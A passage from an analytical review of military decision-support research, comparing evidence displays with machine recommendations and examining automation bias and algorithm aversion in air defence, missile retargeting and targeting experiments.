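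Ratings of this kind were generally high. Officers rated the whole prototype 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness. *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Decision Support System*, a separate study, reported that every participant enjoyed using the system. These results do not establish that participants made better decisions, just as feeling surer of their decisions did not establish this for people overseeing an AI agent.

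The trial would have been more informative if the researchers had run some scenarios with the full prototype and others without Basis for Assessment, keeping the underlying data available elsewhere on the screen. In *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998) describe the same eight-team trial and concede that significant work remained on how to design such systems and train people to use them.

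### The final TADMUS experiment

The programme's last experiment was larger but combined even more changes in a single comparison. Johnston, Fiore and colleagues (2002), in *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision Efficiency*, studied 96 naval officers in 16 teams of six. Eight teams received training in decision-making and teamwork, and their two senior members also used the prototype. The other eight teams received neither. The researchers could not assign teams at random, though they tried to balance the officers' specialties.

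The paper's main measure combines a team's performance with the workload that its members reported:

E = (z_performance - z_workload) / √2

Each z is the number of standard deviations from the average, so a positive score means performance was high relative to the effort people felt they were making. The two senior officers averaged 0.199 with the training and prototype and -0.315 without them. The four supporting members, who never used the prototype themselves, averaged -0.049 with the training and prototype and 0.081 without them.

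Johnston and colleagues conclude that the prototype affected workload and performance only for the people using it. Their formula doesn't fully support this conclusion because all six members of a team share a single performance score, so any gap between the senior officers and their supporting staff has to come from workload. The gap shows that the senior officers' work felt easier relative to that of their teams, but it is not evidence that they judged contacts more accurately.

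The package made the clearest difference to planning and carrying out a response, where teams with it averaged 0.115 and teams without it averaged -0.158. The difference was smaller for detecting and identifying aircraft, at 0.035 against -0.076. Basis for Assessment was supposed to help with identification, so these results don't particularly support the evidence list. Johnston and colleagues mention a separate analysis of the experiment that found better decision-making, but the training could also explain some or all of that improvement.

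*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) describes five teams that used the prototype without the training in 1998, mainly to refine the experiment's procedure. Their results might have helped to separate the effect of the prototype from that of the training. The paper also describes a plan to track the eye movements of the tactical action officers, which could have shown how long each officer looked at the evidence list and whether they looked at it before important decisions. The 2002 paper includes neither the five teams nor any eye-tracking results.

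### What officers do with contrary evidence

Experienced personnel thought the software behind Basis for Assessment used too simple a method to rate and rank threats, so Michael Liebhaber and colleagues studied how people in air defence assess an aircraft. Liebhaber and Feher summarize the results in *Air Threat Assessment* (2002). The participants were US Navy personnel with an average of three and a half years of air-defence experience at sea.

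The studies identified 18 cues, but participants typically used only 6 to 13 of them to assess an aircraft. They gave the most weight to the aircraft's origin, followed by its transponder response, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from a civilian air route, and its radar emissions. Participants seemed to start with a hypothesis, such as "airliner" or "military jet", that determined which cues they checked and what values they expected.

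The researchers found no sign that participants switched hypotheses when the data conflicted with the one they held. Instead, participants fitted the data into their existing hypothesis. In about 36 per cent of the cases with unexpected data, they attributed it to some other cause or inferred a plausible intention behind it. For example, someone who has decided that contact 41 is a light aeroplane might attribute its silence to a broken transponder, while someone who has decided that it is a drone might explain its height as an attempt to pass for a small passenger plane.

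Explaining data away is sometimes reasonable, since transponders do break. Contrary evidence also had some effect, despite the 36 per cent figure. Participants were likely to change their threat rating when just one of the six main cues conflicted with what they expected. Contrary evidence could apparently change how dangerous they thought an aircraft was without changing what they thought it was.

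This partly supports showing a list of contrary evidence. That row has two entries for contact 41, its starting point and its altitude, and both are among the six cues that influenced people most. A long row of minor objections would probably have less effect, because in the model that Liebhaber and colleagues built from their data, the assessor stops after the six main cues unless one of them is unexpected.

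However, an officer could read the whole row, feel a little less sure, and still think contact 41 is a drone. Showing a complete rival explanation, such as "light aeroplane with a broken transponder", and how much of the evidence it explains may fix this. Basis for Assessment allowed something similar by letting officers explore other assessments. Neither TADMUS experiment measured whether officers who did so changed their minds, or whether they changed them in the right cases.

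Liebhaber and colleagues also turned their model into an algorithm that rates threats. It adjusts a starting score for each piece of data. For example, a speed of 250 knots near the coast adds 0.2 to the rating, and 500 knots adds 1.8. Its ratings correlated at 0.708 with those of 17 experienced personnel. The reported p-value of 0.022 matches a correlation of that size across ten pairs of ratings. If there were ten, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.93.

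Even a perfect correlation would show only that the algorithm agrees with people, who may be wrong. Liebhaber and Feher want a threat-assessment system to protect its users from framing, anchoring and confirmation biases, and they also want its threat rankings to match human rankings closely. These aims conflict. An algorithm that copies experts could still help an officer who is tired or has forgotten to check a cue. But if the experts share a blind spot, the algorithm will probably have it too, and so will any list of evidence it selects.

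### Displays that argue with the operator

Later designers tried to make the software respond to an operator's objections. In *Argumentation-based Decision Support in Naval Command & Control*, Irandoust and Benaskeur propose a system for a ship facing several hostile objects at once. Suppose the software ranks missile B as more dangerous than missile A but recommends engaging A first. The operator will probably object, so the software explains, before being asked, that A will enter a blind zone of the ship's fire-control radar while the crew is dealing with B, whereas B will still be in view after the crew has dealt with A. It then answers any further objections.

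The software builds its answers from the constraints that ruled out the other plans. Some constraints are fixed, such as the rules of engagement or a lack of ammunition, but others can change. If a blind zone rules out a plan, for example, the operator can ask whether turning the ship would solve the problem. This is an advantage over a static list because the operator may know of a solution that the software has not evaluated.

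However, the arguments have a narrower purpose than those in Basis for Assessment. The software has already judged both objects hostile, so the arguments are about which to shoot first. The software raises objections in order to answer them, and Irandoust and Benaskeur want it to convince a reluctant operator that its recommendation is sound. That would be valuable when the recommendation is right, but if it is wrong, a persuasive answer to the operator's best objection could remove the last obstacle to a bad decision. Their paper describes a design with worked examples and gives no evidence on how operators would respond.

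Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave objections a stronger role. *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) describes his "ethical governor", a software component that checks a proposed attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and blocks the weapon if the attack would break them. Before a mission, a companion "responsibility advisor" shows the operator what they are authorizing the robot to do and prompts them to accept responsibility for it. If the operator later wants to override the governor and fire, the advisor shows which constraint is blocking the attack.

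The operator therefore sees the case against firing when it matters most, but only if the governor has found an objection. If the software misidentifies a light aeroplane as a drone and detects no other legal obstacle, the governor permits the attack and the advisor gives no explanation. Arkin's design could restrain an operator who is too eager to fire, but it would do little to expose the software's own identification errors.

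Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the governor in simulated missions and built a prototype of the advisor. They do not appear to have published a trial of either one with operators.

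## Is it better to show operators the evidence or a recommendation?

A recommendation usually saves time, and it improves decisions as long as it is right. When it is wrong, operators tend to do worse than they would with a display that only describes the situation. The better choice therefore depends on how often the software errs and which mistakes matter most. Most studies that compare the two directly are small.

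### Starting from the answer

With a status display, an operator works from the data to an action. The operator sees that Contact 41 is silent, is flying straight at the airfield and came from near an airstrip, decides what it probably is, and then decides what to do. A display that reads "Engage" gives only the last step. To check that recommendation, the operator has to work out how the software classified the contact, which data would justify that classification, and whether those data are present. Hutchins and colleagues, citing a 1992 study by Andre and Wickens, describe this as going through the stages in reverse. They expected a commander to run through a mental list of reasons for engaging before giving the order.

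Checking a recommendation uses up some of the time it saves, but an operator who skips the check has no way to notice a mistake.

TADMUS's designers therefore gave officers the reasons along with the software's assessment, as in Basis for Assessment. Officers who tried early versions also wanted the raw data when deciding whether to engage, so the designers let them call it up for any contact. The response manager module named actions, such as jamming, but it also showed why each action was due, with a pointer marking whether the contact had come within the range where that action would work.

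A list of possible actions can influence what officers order even when it does not change their view of the contact. In an experiment on the response manager, officers trained in air warfare saw a map, detailed data about one aircraft and a set of possible responses. The researchers varied the set, and the officers tended to order responses that matched the one they saw. Highly experienced officers were influenced as much as the others. The set did not affect the officers' separate ratings of the threat. If that holds more widely, a list of evidence about what contact 41 is may do little to offset a list of actions that leaves out "hold fire".

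Software can also help people reason forwards, from the evidence to a decision. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) studied 32 professional pilots deciding where to divert a flight. It compared recommendations with "continuous support", which assists throughout the decision instead of giving an answer at the end. Continuous support helped the pilots think beyond the limits of the system, although their forward reasoning could be disrupted. They decided faster when they had both continuous support and recommendations. The result suggests designers don't have to choose between speed and letting people start from the evidence.

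### What happens when the aid is wrong

The experiment closest to contact 41, *Status or Recommendation* (1990), is also one of the oldest. Crocoll and Coury asked people to identify aircraft and respond to them with help from an imperfect aid. Some participants saw the aid's information about the aircraft, some saw a recommended response, and others saw both. The aid's errors did the least harm to participants who saw only the information about the aircraft.

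*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) tested the same distinction on pilots. Ice on a plane's tail calls for roughly the opposite recovery to ice on its wings, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is can make things worse. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display about the icing, and nine had a command display with instructions for responding to it. Compared with pilots who had no aid, those with either display did better when it was accurate and worse when it was inaccurate. With inaccurate displays, performance suffered particularly when pilots had the command display and when they faced types of icing they did not know well.

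A pilot who knows a type of icing can sense that the advice is wrong, but one who has never met it has little experience to check the advice against. The same problem can arise with weapons, because an air-defence operator may have spent years watching for fast jets without ever seeing a drone that flies like a light aeroplane.

A similar pattern appeared in a military simulation, but only when the aid was fairly reliable. *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) tested 18 people who matched friendly units to enemy targets. The software either organized the information or recommended a decision in one of three ways, and it was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent, the software's errors reduced accuracy more with all three kinds of recommendation than with information alone. At 60 per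 cent, errors reduced accuracy with either kind of aid. So showing operators information without a recommendation does not protect against the errors of software that is often wrong.

These results do not apply directly to a pros-and-cons display, because a "status" display in this research can contain a machine's conclusion. A report of ice on the tail is already a diagnosis, and by the same definition the label "attack drone" is status information. The experiments therefore mostly compare a diagnosis with an instruction, while a pros-and-cons display about identity is supposed to help the operator question the diagnosis.

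In air defence, an operator who sees a target labelled "attack drone" needs little more to decide to fire, so a wrong label might do nearly as much harm as a wrong "Engage". Two experiments on supervising an industrial process give some reason to worry, because complacency and automation bias appeared with all three aids tested, despite their different degrees of automation. Removing the instruction to engage from the screen probably helps less than removing the label, or at least explaining it.

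### How reliable does a recommendation have to be?

Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable to recommendations in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. That standard is too strict if the goal is to make the fewest mistakes, because an aid that is nearly always right will rarely mislead anyone.

Suppose, with invented figures, that operators respond to the two displays like this:

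| | Recommendation display | Status display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions when the software is right | 96% | 90% |
| Correct decisions when the software is wrong | 40% | 70% |
| Mistakes in 1,000 contacts, software right on 950 | 38 + 30 = 68 | 95 + 15 = 110 |
| Mistakes in 1,000 contacts, software right on 750 | 30 + 150 = 180 | 75 + 75 = 150 |

In each sum, the first number counts mistakes on contacts that the software judged correctly, and the second counts mistakes on contacts that it got wrong. If r is the share of contacts on which the software is right, the displays do equally well when

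0.96r + 0.40(1 - r) = 0.90r + 0.70(1 - r)

which gives r = 0.83. Above that, the recommendation produces fewer mistakes overall, even though it leads people into more of the software's own errors.

A commander might still prefer the status display with software that is right 95 per cent of the time. The display prevents 15 mistakes on contacts that the software misjudged but adds 57 on contacts that the software judged correctly, so it is the better choice only if the mistakes it prevents are almost four times as bad as the ones it adds. It isn't obvious why they would be, since an operator who overrules a correct "hold fire" and shoots down an airliner does as much harm as one who shoots it down by obeying a wrong "Engage".

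The experiments suggest that a wrong recommendation is usually worse than wrong information, but they don't support a general rule to show status instead of commands. How much the difference matters depends on error rates, which the weapon's developers would have to measure in the conditions where the crew will use it.

### The Tomahawk decision matrix

The US Navy faced this choice when it developed the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller could redirect in flight. Older Tomahawks could not change course after launch. The controller could also leave the new missile circling until a target appeared, such as an air-defence launcher that revealed its position by transmitting. A single strike could involve 128 missiles, too many for anyone to search through by hand.

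Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, describe the screen they designed for choosing a missile. It was a grid called the decision matrix, with a row for each missile and a column for each target. A simplified version, with invented entries, would look like this:

| Missile | New target: launcher | Bridge | Power plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10:00) black circle | Assigned | |
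| B | (6:00) white circle | (7:05) | Assigned |
| C | | (3:14) | Assigned |

The times in brackets show how long the controller has left to redirect each missile. Missile A can hit the launcher if the controller redirects it within ten minutes. The blank cell means missile C cannot attack the launcher. Further rows compared the number of missiles allocated to each target with the number required, so the controller could see whether taking missile A from the bridge would leave too few missiles to attack the bridge.

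The circles were the recommendation. A black circle marked the best fit for the new target, and a white circle marked a poor fit. An algorithm calculated the fit from the time to impact, the priorities already assigned to the missile and the target, whether the missile could loiter, and how much loitering time it had left.

The matrix ranked missiles without giving reasons, and its rankings assumed that someone would attack the launcher. The closest thing to an argument against a choice was the shortage that choice would cause elsewhere. The matrix was therefore not a pros-and-cons display, although people sometimes cite it as an example of weighing options.

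### What Cummings found about automation bias

Cummings and Guerlain tested a paper version of the matrix on 64 engineering students at the University of Virginia. Each student had about an hour and a half of training and had to pass a quiz on reading the matrix. Six other students failed the quiz. Those who passed then made two decisions, one with the circles and one without, while classmates timed them with stopwatches.

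For half the students, the circles pointed to the wrong missile. These students had intelligence that made another missile the better choice, but the algorithm could not take it into account. This kind of error is realistic. Cummings and Guerlain describe a controller who might want to save a missile for a second target after hearing that one will probably appear soon.

The circles made the students significantly faster, whether or not the recommendation was right. They did not significantly change overall accuracy (p = 0.222), but students were significantly less accurate when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). Students given a wrong recommendation took no longer than those given a right one, which suggests that many did not work through the conflict between the circles and the intelligence.

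This result falls short of demonstrating automation bias, though later writers tend to treat it as a demonstration. Students could have answered worse in the wrong-advice scenario because it was harder, since they had to combine the matrix with extra intelligence. The paper does not report a comparison with people who faced the same scenario and intelligence without the circles, which would have tested this explanation. The statistical test is also meant for pairs of answers from the same person, but the students who saw right and wrong recommendations were apparently different people. Cummings and Guerlain write that the result does not establish cause and effect, only that the aid seems to induce a bias.

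Cummings and Guerlain removed the circles from the next prototype. The software still worked out which missiles could reach the target and filled in the cells, but the controller chose among the candidates unaided. The researchers planned to reconsider the ranking once they had seen how people used the new version.

This was a sensible division of work, but the automated part could also hide errors. A blank cell removes an option without explanation. If the software had the wrong fuel figure for missile C, the controller would have no reason to reconsider that missile. A controller who sees no bad recommendation may also feel safer than they should.

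Forty-two Navy participants used the next version in a computer simulation, described in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004). The paper does not compare ranked with unranked missiles, so we can't tell from it whether dropping the circles helped. Its main finding was unplanned and concerned a chat window that the researchers had put beside the matrix to measure workload. They told participants that answering messages was their least important task, but many answered while urgent retargeting decisions waited. Those who did had lower scores for speed and accuracy, although the correlation was modest (-0.292) and accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores.

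The finding weakens the case for evidence displays, because they improve judgment only if the operator spends time on them. A controller who is busy answering messages may find a recommendation shown as a black circle more useful than a well-organized grid of evidence.

### The trade-off between good days and bad days

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues found support for the idea that more automation generally helps when it works and hurts when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, they call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher a tree is, the harder it falls.

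For each experiment, the researchers put the aids in order from least to most automated and ranked people's performance with each. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Without ties, it is

τ = (C - D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. A tau of +1 would mean that people always did better with more automation, and -1 that they always did worse.

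The average was +0.51 across 16 studies in routine conditions and -0.34 across the nine studies that tested what happened when the aid failed. The gap looked wider in the six studies where the more automated aid moved from analysing information to choosing an action, which is the difference between a status display and a recommendation. In those studies, the averages were +0.68 in routine conditions and -0.90 when the aid failed.

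Those last figures don't settle the matter in favour of status displays. Only two of the six studies appear to have supplied a result for failure, so the -0.90 is based on very little data. "Failure" also meant that the aid stopped working altogether and people had to do the task by hand. For contact 41, that would be a blank screen, not a false label. The meta-analysis instead counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, and the average for situation awareness was only -0.29. Of the 11 studies that measured situation awareness, five found that it declined with more automation, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

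The method also recorded only whether each difference was statistically significant, not how large it was. The participants were students in all but four of the studies.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, objected that the evidence for the trade-off was weak outside the laboratory. They tested it with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, varying how much of the work a computerized procedure system did. More automation did not make crews significantly worse at handling failures, and it improved their situation awareness on the researchers' measure. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so designers should not expect to deduce control-room performance from laboratory tasks.

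Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulator study had tested a different kind of failure, in which a valve in the plant failed but the procedure system kept working. Good automation would be expected to help people deal with a broken valve. The study could not show a trade-off because it did not measure routine performance. With eight crews in each condition, it could also easily have missed a real effect. Its awareness questions covered how important various readings were, not what those readings were at the time. The operators' own ratings, however, did suggest that they felt more out of touch with higher automation.

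The reply is convincing on its main point. An equivalent test for contact 41 would have the software mislabel the aircraft, and the nuclear study did nothing like that. But Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they call the question open. Professionals may cope better than students because they know what normal data look like, or worse if they have stopped checking the data after years of correct advice.

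### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has been testing whether software can suggest plans to the people who direct air battles. The test series, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), began in April 2025 with a two-week event in Las Vegas. Military personnel and developers built small prototype tools together at the event, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

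The Department of War reports that in DASH 2, held in August 2025, two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. It also reports that the software was about as accurate as people after two weeks of development. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* adds that machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people alone.

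The software did even better in DASH 3. According to Nellis Air Force Base, it took less than a minute to produce plans that accounted for risk, fuel, timing and routes, and 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

This comparison favors the machine because it matches the best machine against typical human performance, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. It is good evidence that software can draft plans faster than people, and often better ones. It does not show whether a commander who receives those plans chooses well among them. People who write several plans and discard the bad ones may end up with a good plan even if half their drafts are poor.

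The trials may have measured some of this. MeriTalk reports that the DASH 2 teams first watched operations without machine help, then designed and tested tools to support people's decisions. But the headline figures cover the number of options and their validity. They don't measure whether commanders chose better plans with the tools than without them, or whether anyone rejected a bad plan that the software had ranked first.

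In DASH 2, only 70 per cent of one system's recommendations were valid, though the Department of War says that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the enthusiasm of the official announcement with an officer's measured assessment, which stressed that a human has to decide whether a plan is right.

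That decision becomes harder as the software generates more plans. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is about 300 per problem, and no commander can read 300 plans during an air battle. Software will have to cut them down to a few, and putting a plan on that short list in effect recommends it, even if it isn't labelled as a recommendation. If 97 per cent of the plans are viable, a commander who picked at random would almost always get a viable one. The commander can improve on that only by picking out the best plans or catching the 3 per cent that would fail, and a ranked list gives little help with either unless it also shows what is wrong with the top plan.

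## Do military personnel over-trust machine advice or reject it?

Military personnel sometimes over-trust machine advice and sometimes reject it. In experiments so far, they have more often stuck to their own judgment or preferred a human source than followed a machine's mistaken advice. This is only limited reassurance, because most of the experiments recorded which source people preferred or how often they changed their minds, but not whether they chose well. Many participants were also cadets working at a computer with no lives at stake.

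### Nine thousand adults identify aircraft

The largest experiment gave a military task to civilians. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

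After most answers, participants received the advice "friendly" or "enemy" and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was right and whether it supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They also varied whether the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time after receiving advice. With AI advice, the rate depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people with the least background switched 20 per cent of the time, those in the middle 25 per cent and those with the most 16 per cent. The curve was steepest for familiarity alone, with the switching rate rising from 19 per cent to 29 and then falling to 22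 as familiarity increased.

Horowitz and Kahn compare this curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. On their account, complete beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge rely on it about as much as they should.

Switching rates alone can't establish this, but one result does concern accuracy. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than creating one rose with knowledge of AI, from around 50 per cent to nearly 70. But few participants were at the expert end of the scale, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

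Most participants were also poor at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers on five practice pictures, when guessing would average 2.5. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, and participants did seem to allow for their own ability. Those who got every practice picture wrong changed their answers after more than 25 per cent of the AI's advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores.

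### What the West Point percentages mean

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey (2022) who had attended university and were no older than 25. Their main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where the picture always showed enough to work out the right answer.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
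|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516 rounds) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592 rounds) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
| Commission errors when the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first two rows appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, so 3.9 per cent understates how often wrong advice misled cadets. Since the researchers chose right or wrong advice at random, about half the rounds should have had wrong advice. On that estimate, wrong advice misled cadets in 20 of 258 rounds (7.8 per cent) and civilians in 143 of 796 (18.0 per cent), close to the adjusted figures in the bottom row. On either measure, the cadets' rate of commission errors was less than half the civilians' rate.

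The second row is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call the result algorithm aversion, but they count advice as followed only if a cadet changed an answer to match it. A cadet who answers "enemy" and then receives correct advice of "enemy" has nothing to change. The count of rejections seems to include such rounds. Otherwise, cadets would have started with a wrong answer and kept it in 229 of about 258 rounds with correct advice, which is implausible given that they got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right.

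If cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, they had already answered correctly in about 199 of those 258 rounds. In the other 59 or so, they kept a wrong answer about 30 times and accepted the correction about 29 times. Civilians got 52 per cent right in practice, so by the same calculation they accepted only about 78 of 382 corrections. The true figures could be quite different, because people may have been less accurate under time pressure and the advice may not have split exactly in half. But the near-identical percentages in the table are poor evidence that cadets and civilians were equally averse to good advice.

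If the correction is right, stubbornness doesn't fully explain the cadets' low error rate. They changed their answers after only 14 per cent of all advice, compared with 23 per cent for civilians, and a person who ignores all advice makes no commission errors. But under the correction, cadets also accepted about half of the advice that would have fixed their mistakes, while civilians accepted a fifth.

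Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets all attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and took the test three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The adjusted figures allow for age, sex, trust in AI, AI background and practice scores, but none of these significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. That counts somewhat against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets, although the model used for the adjustment could not have detected a curved relationship like the one in the nine-country survey.

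Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to civilians. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human had no significant effect on the cadets. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration, and giving more weight to a well-tested system is sensible. In this experiment, however, the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the untested one. An operator could make the same mistake if a screen showed that the software had passed its tests, but those tests covered fast jets and contact 41 was a slow drone.

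None of these results concerns omission errors.

### Pilots choosing between a controller and an AI

French aircrew cared more than the cadets about whether a human or a machine was advising them. In *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024) simulated close air support, in which aircraft attack ground targets near friendly troops, with 37 student pilots and 37 operational pilots and navigators, all men. On each of 64 trials, participants read a description of the target and saw two satellite images of different places, one from a human controller on the ground and the other from an autonomous drone with AI. Each source had a stated reliability of 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent, and participants had five seconds to choose an image.

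| | Operational aircrew | Student pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Controller more reliable: chose the controller's image | 89% | 76% |
| AI more reliable: chose the AI's image | 72% | 63% |
| Equally reliable: chose the controller's image | 71% | 60% |

Both groups usually followed the more reliable source, but less consistently when that source was the AI. Marchand and colleagues had expected the older, more experienced aircrew to favour the machine when the two sources were equally reliable, but the aircrew favoured the human controller. The students' preference for the controller could have been due to chance (p = 0.07), and so could the difference between the groups (p = 0.08). The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that experience strengthens the preference for humans. Even if the difference is real, age could explain it, because the aircrew were 14 years older on average.

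Preferring the controller doesn't affect accuracy when the controller and the AI are equally reliable, but it lowers accuracy when the AI is more reliable. Operational aircrew picked the less reliable source on 28 per cent of trials when that source was the controller, but on only 11 per cent when it was the AI. If the stated reliabilities were true, choosing the less reliable controller this often would lead to more attacks on the wrong place.

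But the researchers designed each pair of images so that people would be equally likely to choose either one. There was no correct target, so the results measure preference and can't be used to calculate an error rate. Participants also had to choose one of the images, whereas a real pilot with two conflicting pictures of the target could ask the controller to check or decide not to attack.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting screen

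The experiments closest to a real approval decision come from Israel. *Black Box Warfare*, by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers reconstructed the interface of an AI decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. According to the project plan, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants would assess intelligence about a target, supplied by either an AI or human analysts.

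Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, found that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers. The gap was larger when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, but more detailed information eliminated it. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is "a single study with clear limitations".

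The paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), calls the result "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives the size of the gap. In an experiment that splits 1,000 people into two equal groups, with each person making one decision, a gap of six or seven percentage points could be statistically significant, and so could a gap of 30 points, which would matter far more to a commander.

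Even a large gap would not rule out automation bias, because comparing two sources shows only which one people trust more, not whether they trust either too much. Suppose 60 of every 100 proposed strikes are sound, and participants approve 80 when a human officer proposes them and 70 when an AI does. They trust the AI less than the officer, but they still approve at least ten unsound strikes proposed by the AI.

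Lower approval of the AI's strikes is also not necessarily algorithm aversion. A participant who has worked with intelligence officers for years but knows nothing about the AI's accuracy could reasonably demand more from the AI before approving a strike that might kill many civilians. We could call the lower approval a mistake only if we knew that the AI was at least as accurate as the officers.

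### Did closing the gap improve judgment?

The Israeli result about detailed information is the most relevant to a pros-and-cons display, because it suggests that what the screen shows can change how people treat a machine's recommendation. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features, which show part of the basis for a recommendation, reduced aversion and promoted "more thoughtful evaluations". A reader commenting on Schneier's post describes the addition as three points of source data in each strike scenario.

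But the change in approvals could reflect either better judgment or a lower threshold for approval. In the invented example below, 60 of 100 strikes proposed by an AI are sound. Participants approve 60 when they see little data. With more data they approve 70, which matches their approval rate for strikes proposed by humans.

| | Sound strikes approved (of 60) | Unsound strikes approved (of 40) | Total approved | Sensitivity (d') |
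|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little data | 45 | 15 | 60 | 0.99 |
| More data, if it helps people judge | 57 | 13 | 70 | 2.10 |
| More data, if it only reassures them | 50 | 20 | 70 | 0.97 |

The gap closes completely in both lower rows, but people judge better only in the middle one. In the bottom row, they approve five more unsound strikes. The gap could also close because people become more critical of strikes that human officers propose.

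The gap may close because participants who are given three pieces of evidence can judge that evidence instead of relying only on who made the recommendation. That would be good news. But people may also find a recommendation more convincing simply because data accompanies it, whether or not they check the data. Researchers could test these explanations by putting an error in the source data of some scenarios, such as a sighting that is three weeks old, and seeing whether approvals fall.

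It is unclear from the public accounts whether any of the source data counted against a strike. If all of it supported the AI's recommendation, participants saw only the first row of the table for contact 41. The abstract's phrase "more thoughtful" is encouraging, but a person can think carefully about one-sided evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion.

The reader's comment implies that only the second experiment included source data. If so, any other difference between the experiments could also have helped to close the gap. Randomly assigning participants to receive more or less data within one experiment would give stronger evidence of the data's effect.

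According to the same comment, men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. These traits don't make a target more likely to be genuine, but they may influence how much harm to civilians a person will accept, a question with no agreed right answer.

### Cadets who could see the target themselves

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian experiment in which machine advice made no detectable difference. 81 trainee officers played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remotely controlled weapon. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached or walked past friendly personnel and produced a weapon, a camera or a phone, and could shoot by clicking a mouse. Some clips had text labels like those of a real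 target-recognition system, which could be right or wrong.

In the first round, 54 trainees made the correct decision 77.6 per cent of the time, and the labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that the stranger was too easy to see for the labels to matter, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 trainees. Accuracy fell to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still had no significant effect.

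*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter account of the same experiment by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, offers two explanations. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and people tend to trust their own eyes over second-hand information. Many trainees also said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake.

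Trainees who lost trust in the labels and ignored them were right to do so by the standard of appropriate reliance. Half the labels were wrong, so a label was about as informative as a coin toss. The experiment can't show whether trainees would also have ignored labels that were right 95 per cent of the time.

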